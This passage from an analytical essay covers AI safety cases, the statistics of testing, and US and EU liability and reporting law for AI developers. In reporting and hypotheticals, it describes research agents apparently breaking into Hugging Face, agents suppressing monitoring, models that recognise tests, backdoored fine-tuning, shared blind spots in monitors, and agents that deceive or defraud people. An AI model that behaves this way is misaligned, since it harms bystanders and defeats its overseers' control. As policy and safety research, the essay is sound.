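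Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of AI safety cases. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and revise it until the system is retired. AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made once the model is finished, that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made during development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument for its safety.

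A safety case about release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents that did most of the damage were running a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had warned in January, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, that models can do harm without ever reaching outside users. They wanted independent auditors to examine a company's internal use of its models and how it makes safety decisions.

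Feakins and colleagues also object that nobody has settled what counts as a hazard. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who decides. The proposal in effect fails to separate a hazard from the severity of its worst result. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor the Hugging Face break-in would have met its threshold. A small safety team has good reason to start with the worst outcomes, but it should write down the hazards it is leaving aside.

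The comparison with aircraft is also less helpful than it sounds. Unlike an engine's designers, who can explain why a turbine blade will hold, a model's developers usually cannot explain which training decisions made it behave well. They therefore have to rely on testing more than an aircraft maker does.

### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that n independent tests all come back clean is

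(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, the answer is

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day, the company cannot rule out

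1,000,000 × 0.0003 = 300

serious failures every day. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the company would need three million clean tests. To meet the aviation limit of one in a billion, it would need three billion.

Even these figures assume that the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other. If testers invent 100 situations and word each one 100 ways, the 10,000 results may provide little more information than 100 tests would, and the limit could be as high as 3 percent.

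A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches and led the drafting of its safety framework, wrote about this problem in *The Atlantic* after leaving the company. Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026) reports his warning that models are getting better at detecting tests and may therefore mislead developers by acting differently in use. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 1,000 of the 10,000 results are evidence of its ordinary behaviour. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises to 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures a day. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit on that rate.

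Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust only during them. Its engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI developer may not know that its model has learned to recognize tests and behave better when tested.

A company can instead count failures in real use. At a million uses a day, three days without a failure would bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million. But the company has to notice every failure, and the public bears the risk while it counts. Robinson thinks OpenAI has worked much like this, writing that it "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026).

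### A result that researchers did not expect

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which describes a side effect of fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave alarming answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, so the flawed code alone was not the cause.

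Before publishing, the researchers surveyed other AI researchers to find out whether they would have predicted this. They gave them a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the model's mention of Hitler. The survey is unusually good evidence about foreseeability because the respondents did not know which results were real. Courts normally have to ask experts what they would have expected when the outcome is already known.

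A developer who released such a model in 2024 could therefore compare itself to the factory in *Doughty*, where nobody suspected the cover was dangerous. That defence would fail after February 2025, because the paper was public and attracted wide attention.

As in *Hughes*, though, much depends on how a court describes the danger. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning, even on harmless examples, can weaken a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests. If the danger is that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety in ways unrelated to the examples, it was known before Betley's experiment. A rule like the chemical industry's management-of-change rule would also have covered it, even if nobody had a particular danger in mind.

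Retesting would also have been cheap. If a model gives an alarming answer to one question in five, the chance that 20 questions all produce acceptable answers is

0.8²⁰ = 0.01

The rate would be lower for questions the researchers had not selected, but a few hundred of those would probably still have been enough.

In a variant of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model gave alarming answers about half the time when the phrase was present, but less than one time in a thousand when it was absent. A tester who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model on retesting.

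### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought that no method could find every hazard in a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody can fully foresee, and tight coupling means that a fault spreads before anyone has time to understand it. Perrow called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because he argued that they were bound to happen eventually. Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complicated.

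Sam Altman made a similar remark about AI on 15 September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology" (The News International, *Altman says AI accidents are coming*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from accidents as aviation does, and named the FAA and the NTSB as models. In the same conversation he said he was "very confident" that the industry could develop AI safely (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety*, 2026). He also said that laboratories should be ready to slow down or stop if they cannot control the risks (Gizchina, *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable*, 2026). By October he was distinguishing "bad things", which the world would have to accept, from "catastrophic risks", which it should not (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says the world has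 to accept the ‘bad things’*, 2026).

Altman's view has some historical support. High-pressure steam engines exploded often in the early nineteenth century, until engineers understood them better. But Perrow thought society should abandon technologies whose accidents were both unavoidable and catastrophic, including nuclear power.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) accept in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that complexity makes design errors harder to find, but they reject Perrow's claim that it makes accidents inevitable in whole industries. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. He rated manufacturing as much safer, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex a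 system was partly from how often it failed, which would make the argument circular.

In their view, the risk depends on design. Air traffic would be tightly coupled if aircraft flew close together, so controllers keep them far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Engineers also have better options than adding safety devices, such as eliminating the hazard. They do not always choose a more loosely coupled design because it is usually less efficient.

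Leveson and colleagues make the stronger argument, at least about the Hugging Face break-in. Hundreds of agents could coordinate because they shared one software service. OpenAI chose that arrangement and could have given each agent its own copy. The coupling that made the break-in possible was visible in the design, even if the details may have been hard to predict. Their argument is weaker for the inside of a model, where developers cannot simply separate the interacting parts.

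In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Robinson, like Altman, calls human error "inevitable", but he wants AI companies to work like the aviation or nuclear industry so that an error does not become a disaster. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his proposal for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Both Altman and Robinson cite aviation, but Altman's examples are about learning after an accident. Robinson wants AI companies to copy the safety analysis that the FAA also requires before an aircraft carries passengers.

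His call for planning is stronger than his call for redundancy, which Leveson and colleagues rank among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second rubber seal in case the first failed, but cold weather caused both to fail. Having the backup had also made managers more willing to launch.

AI companies could make this mistake by using one model to watch another. Suppose each of two monitoring models misses 1 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same action only once in 10,000 times. If a fifth of each one's misses come from a blind spot they share, perhaps because they learned from the same data, the chance that both miss is

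0.002 + 0.008 × 0.008 = 0.00206

or about 1 in 500, some twenty times worse. Layers of different kinds, such as a monitoring model and a network with no route to the internet, are less likely to fail together.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison say that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop much of it, that it is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks far more than about those of nuclear weapons. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, because it can supply concepts and warn against policies that would not work for AI.

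Many of these objections concern treaties and arms races, so they matter less to Robinson, who was writing about how power plants operate. His difficulty is technical. A nuclear engineer can calculate how much heat a reactor will give off after it shuts down and choose pumps to match, but no developer can yet calculate what an agent will attempt when its task turns out to be impossible. The protective layers around the agent therefore have to allow for anything it can reach.

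## Statutes and liability proposals for AI developers

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have written the negligence standard into a statute for AI developers. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to keep a model from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. A court judging that care would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with competitors' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, so never having looked for a hazard would have counted against a developer.

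Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later he signed SB 53, which takes a different approach. According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and most of the duties took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. As the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan noted in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, SB 53 retains the idea of reasonable care in the legislature's findings. These refer to developers "taking due care" that is "proportional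 to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but they impose no duty.

The main question under SB 53 is whether a developer followed its published framework, whereas a court applying SB 1047 would have asked whether the developer had done enough. A company with an undemanding framework can therefore comply with SB 53 easily. The advantage is that an official can compare a company's conduct with its framework before anybody gets hurt. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The group would have to show only that OpenAI had departed from its framework, not that the release was careless.

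### The Hugging Face break-in under the reporting laws

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same words. Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it.

| Reportable incident | What must have happened | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
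| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or tampering with them | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far below the threshold |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | No harm needed, but the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Open to argument |

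The fourth category has three elements: the model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", it must have done so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and the incident must show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena thought the second element was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task. They considered the third element the hardest to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and did little financial damage.

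Later evidence somewhat strengthens the case for reporting. Wijk and colleagues identified the agents' main motive as learning how the scorer worked, which looks more like deceiving the developer than anything known in July. But many agents were frank about their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could have read. A different incident may fit the category better. Boone reports that California's complaint cites an October announcement by OpenAI that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were not taking a test, so the only remaining disputes would be over deception and the increase in catastrophic risk.

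A company often cannot tell whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and a report is meant to start that investigation. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the laws also require reports to contain little more than a date and a brief summary, far less than OpenAI published voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena would make companies report anything unexpected that reveals dangerous capabilities or a security failure, whether or not it did harm. SB 1047 came closer to this, because its reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

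### "Known and reasonably foreseeable" risks in the EU

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the idea of constructive knowledge. Under Article 9, the developer of a high-risk AI system must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The developer must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, a phrase the Act shares with European machinery law. It must repeat this work throughout the system's life and take account of what it learns after the sale. A company therefore cannot avoid the duty by saying it did not know about a risk it never looked for.

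But Article 9 applies to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, and an ordinary chatbot usually falls outside it. It is also not yet in force. Developers were to comply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other European safety laws already cover.

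The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A systemic risk is one that could spread widely because of a model's reach or its actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on matters such as public safety. The European Commission has been able to fine companies for violations since 2 August 2026.

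A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to meet these duties. Developers of the most capable models must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Those that refuse, as Meta did, must do so another way.

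Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, without first having to show that a catastrophe has become more likely. But the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack may fall outside the rules, because the Act excludes models used for research or development before release. That exclusion would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

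### Federal bills and the threat to state laws

Ramakrishnan describes two federal bills that would create a duty for AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would let people sue developers under rules based on product liability. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty. That wording would help the family of a ChatGPT user more than it would help Hugging Face, a bystander that the agents attacked.

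The second bill would also override some state laws, a step Congress considered in 2025. A House budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a similar provision in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up for States’*, 2025), and Congress passed the bill without it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order cannot repeal them. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July 2026, still treated the three reporting laws as valid. If Congress does override state law, the effect will depend largely on whether it displaces only AI statutes or ordinary negligence claims as well.

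### Standards and promises as evidence

A framework that a company publishes to satisfy a regulator can also be used against it in court. According to Lawfare, judges generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, industry customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. If the injured person shows that a standard existed, that it dealt with this kind of hazard, and that the company departed from it, the jury can infer that the company was careless. At Flixborough, the departure from the British Standard that called for a higher test pressure would have been such evidence in a negligence case.

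SB 53 makes it easier to show that a large developer knew of a standard, because the developer has to describe how its framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. A company that lists a standard can hardly claim later that it was unaware of it, whereas the anaesthetist in *Roe* could say he had never heard of dyeing disinfectant.

A company's own rules are evidence of what it thought necessary and feasible, but courts do not usually treat them as the legal standard. If they did, the company with the most ambitious rules would run the greatest legal risk, and its lawyers would advise it to promise less. SB 53 partly creates an incentive to promise less, since it penalizes companies for breaking their own commitments.

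In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol "falls short of best practices or relevant standards" and the shortfall contributed materially to the harm. The law professor Weil objects in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so following the best known practice may not be enough. If courts used Anthropic's rule as the only test, it would also be more lenient than ordinary negligence law, because under *The TJ Hooper* a company can be negligent even if it follows its industry's usual practice.

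### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan wants negligence to remain the main rule for AI developers. Product liability generally covers only what a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a model that escapes during testing. Negligence covers any activity that foreseeably endangers people, and it lets a court weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose each answer is worth $1 to the person who asks but earns the developer one cent. One answer in 10 million contributes to a death, for which a court would award $5 million. The expected harm is

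$5,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.50 per answer

Under strict liability, the developer loses 49 cents on every answer, so it will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, refusing would cost users $1 to prevent 50 cents of harm, so by Hand's formula the developer was right to answer and does not have to pay.

But negligence law also has two gaps, which Ramakrishnan thinks judges should close. One is that it mainly protects against injury and property damage. If a model-powered sales agent cheats a customer, the developer may owe no duty of care, because the customer lost only money. The same gap could affect Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything, but forces the company to spend heavily on investigating. This could be a federal crime if a person did it, yet tort law offers the company no compensation. He proposes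 that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. There is some precedent in a 2023 case, in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who committed the fraud, because the bank allegedly should have known of the danger.

The other gap is the difficulty of proving carelessness. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, his parents have to find out what the developer did wrong, and the best experts may have worked for the industry or depend on it for access to models. Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness from the chatbot's behaviour itself. Courts already allow this for some accidents, such as when a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The developer could still show that it had been careful,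 and under a stronger version of the rule it would have to prove this to win.

The inference is reliable only if careful developers have far fewer such failures than careless ones. Suppose one developer in ten is careless, and all have the same number of users. If a careless developer's models misbehave 100 times as often, then the share of victims harmed by careless developers is

(0.1 × 100) ÷ (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.92

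If care only halves the rate of misbehaviour, the share is

(0.1 × 2) ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.18

and most victims would be suing a developer that had been careful. The inference is therefore safest for failures that known precautions prevent well. It is weaker for surprises such as the hostile answers in Betley's experiment with insecure code.

### Weil's case for strict liability

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

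Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for such cases. The developer would have to pay if the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong had a person done it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the victims would get their case to a jury, but the developer would win if the jury believed it had been careful. The two rules therefore give different results only when the developer was careful, because under negligence the victims would then bear the loss themselves.

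Weil also thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether he needed such a heavy car. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI companies used the usual safety techniques, not whether they should have built the system at all.

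Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find the decision to release a product careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also looked for developers who had argued in court that nobody could have predicted or prevented a model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. The developers in the cases he found all said they had taken reasonable precautions. He has the better argument about what the law permits, but Weil may be right about what judges will do, since few have had to decide. Florida's suit against OpenAI pleads both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026).

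Weil would base strict liability on the old rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Courts have usually applied that rule to people who use a dangerous thing, not those who sell it. The American Law Institute's current summary of the law also excludes activities in common use from the rule. As more companies develop models with dangerous capabilities, it will become harder to call the activity uncommon.

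Even under strict liability, a company bankrupted by a catastrophe could not pay the full damages, so Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and manipulates people into taking part when it cannot recruit them honestly. Some of them suffer severe side effects. The harm is limited, but it shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, and another system might do so on a far larger scale. Weil would make the developer pay for that larger risk as well as for the injuries.

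This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If a court can collect at most $10 billion from the company for each near miss, and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages can reflect a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion, which Weil admits would probably be too little for the most extreme risks. A court would also need to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, which testing a model cannot reliably establish.

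### Would liability slow useful software?

Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage useful products, as it did with vaccines. It probably drove some useful vaccines off the market or reduced their production, and research revived after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability. An AI developer facing strict liability might similarly avoid medical or mental health services and sell coding tools to businesses instead.

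Weil replies that the rewards of AI are large enough for companies to keep investing even if they pay for all the harm they cause. Liability would become a serious obstacle only when the expected harm is comparable to the benefits, and at that point he thinks a developer should slow down. Companies can also raise their prices. In the medicine-dose example, an answer worth $1 to the user would still sell for 51 cents.

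That reply works when the people who benefit also pay. It is less persuasive for a free chatbot or an openly released model, whose developer may earn little from the good it does. Weil would have the government subsidise such benefits. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from making its model refuse medical questions, because each answer would still expose the developer to a lawsuit. The government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answer, which would be difficult to administer. Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore stronger for ordinary consumer services. Weil's rule makes more sense for harm to strangers, who cannot protect themselves by choosing another product.

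### When the company cannot pay

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also works better when a catastrophe would cost more than the company owns. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last three columns of the table below add the cost of each programme to the damages the company can expect to pay. Under strict liability, for instance, the basic programme costs $10 million plus 1 percent of $5 billion, or $60 million.

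| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts accept the advanced programme | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

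Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the company. Under negligence, the company will choose the advanced programme if that is enough to protect it from liability. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, the company does best to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive programme would cost $150 million and reduce expected harm by $800 million, yet neither rule makes it worthwhile for the company. Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one.

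Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to cover the full $200 billion would charge far more for the basic programme. Weil has proposed insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. But insurers may be unable to cover such a sum, as Anthropic has warned its investors.

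### The disincentive to investigate

Ramakrishnan's most serious concern is that liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers and telling others about them. A company's test records can help a victim show both that the company knew of the danger and that its model caused the harm. He considers this disincentive especially worrying for AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies that build the models.

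In California's suit, for example, the attorney general uses two of OpenAI's own publications against it, Boone reports. One is the announcement about agents disabling monitoring, and the other is a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI published the second while it was already under investigation, so the disincentive to publish is not overwhelming. But the state also alleges that OpenAI had not made public most of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. Legal risk could explain this, but there could be other reasons.

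A rule that counts knowable hazards, like the duty to test in *Borel*, removes part of the problem, but it works best when the remedy is cheap. Take the earlier example of a $1 million test with a one in five chance of revealing a $50 million hazard, and suppose that the only remedy is a delay costing $40 million instead of a warning costing $5 million. Testing, and delaying the release if necessary, costs on average

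$1 million + 0.2 × $40 million = $9 million

If victims recover a share q of their losses, not testing costs

0.2 × $50 million × q = $10 million × q

so the company will test only if it expects to pay for more than 90 percent of the harm. With the warning, the figure was 20 percent. A hazard in a model may be closer to the expensive case, because developers often cannot remove a fault without retraining the model or postponing its release.

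The rule also doesn't make causation easier to prove. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do with it, but one that publishes the weights may never know. After a cyberattack, the victims would find it harder to prove that a published model had helped the attacker. Ramakrishnan thinks that strict liability would strengthen this incentive to publish weights, because a developer would gain nothing in court by choosing the safer method of hosting the model itself. Under negligence, however, an unjustifiably risky release could itself count as carelessness.

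He suggests several changes legislatures could make. A developer that loses a lawsuit could pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for not hiring such investigators. A developer could also face penalties for leaving out a safety measure that a comparable competitor used, if that measure might have prevented the catastrophe. This last proposal would let a single careful company raise the standard for its competitors. Choi's professional standard, by contrast, would protect a developer that followed the majority.

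Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now wants laws that require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and that let independent experts or officials check their work. He changed his mind because he thinks highly dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge.

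Badly written regulation can create the same disincentive. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, it can report less by assessing less. SB 53 has some of this weakness because it requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but lets them decide how thorough those assessments are. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements, have companies report at regular intervals, and let them combine reports anonymously so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. OSHA's process safety standard already sets such a minimum for hazard analyses at the chemical plants it covers.
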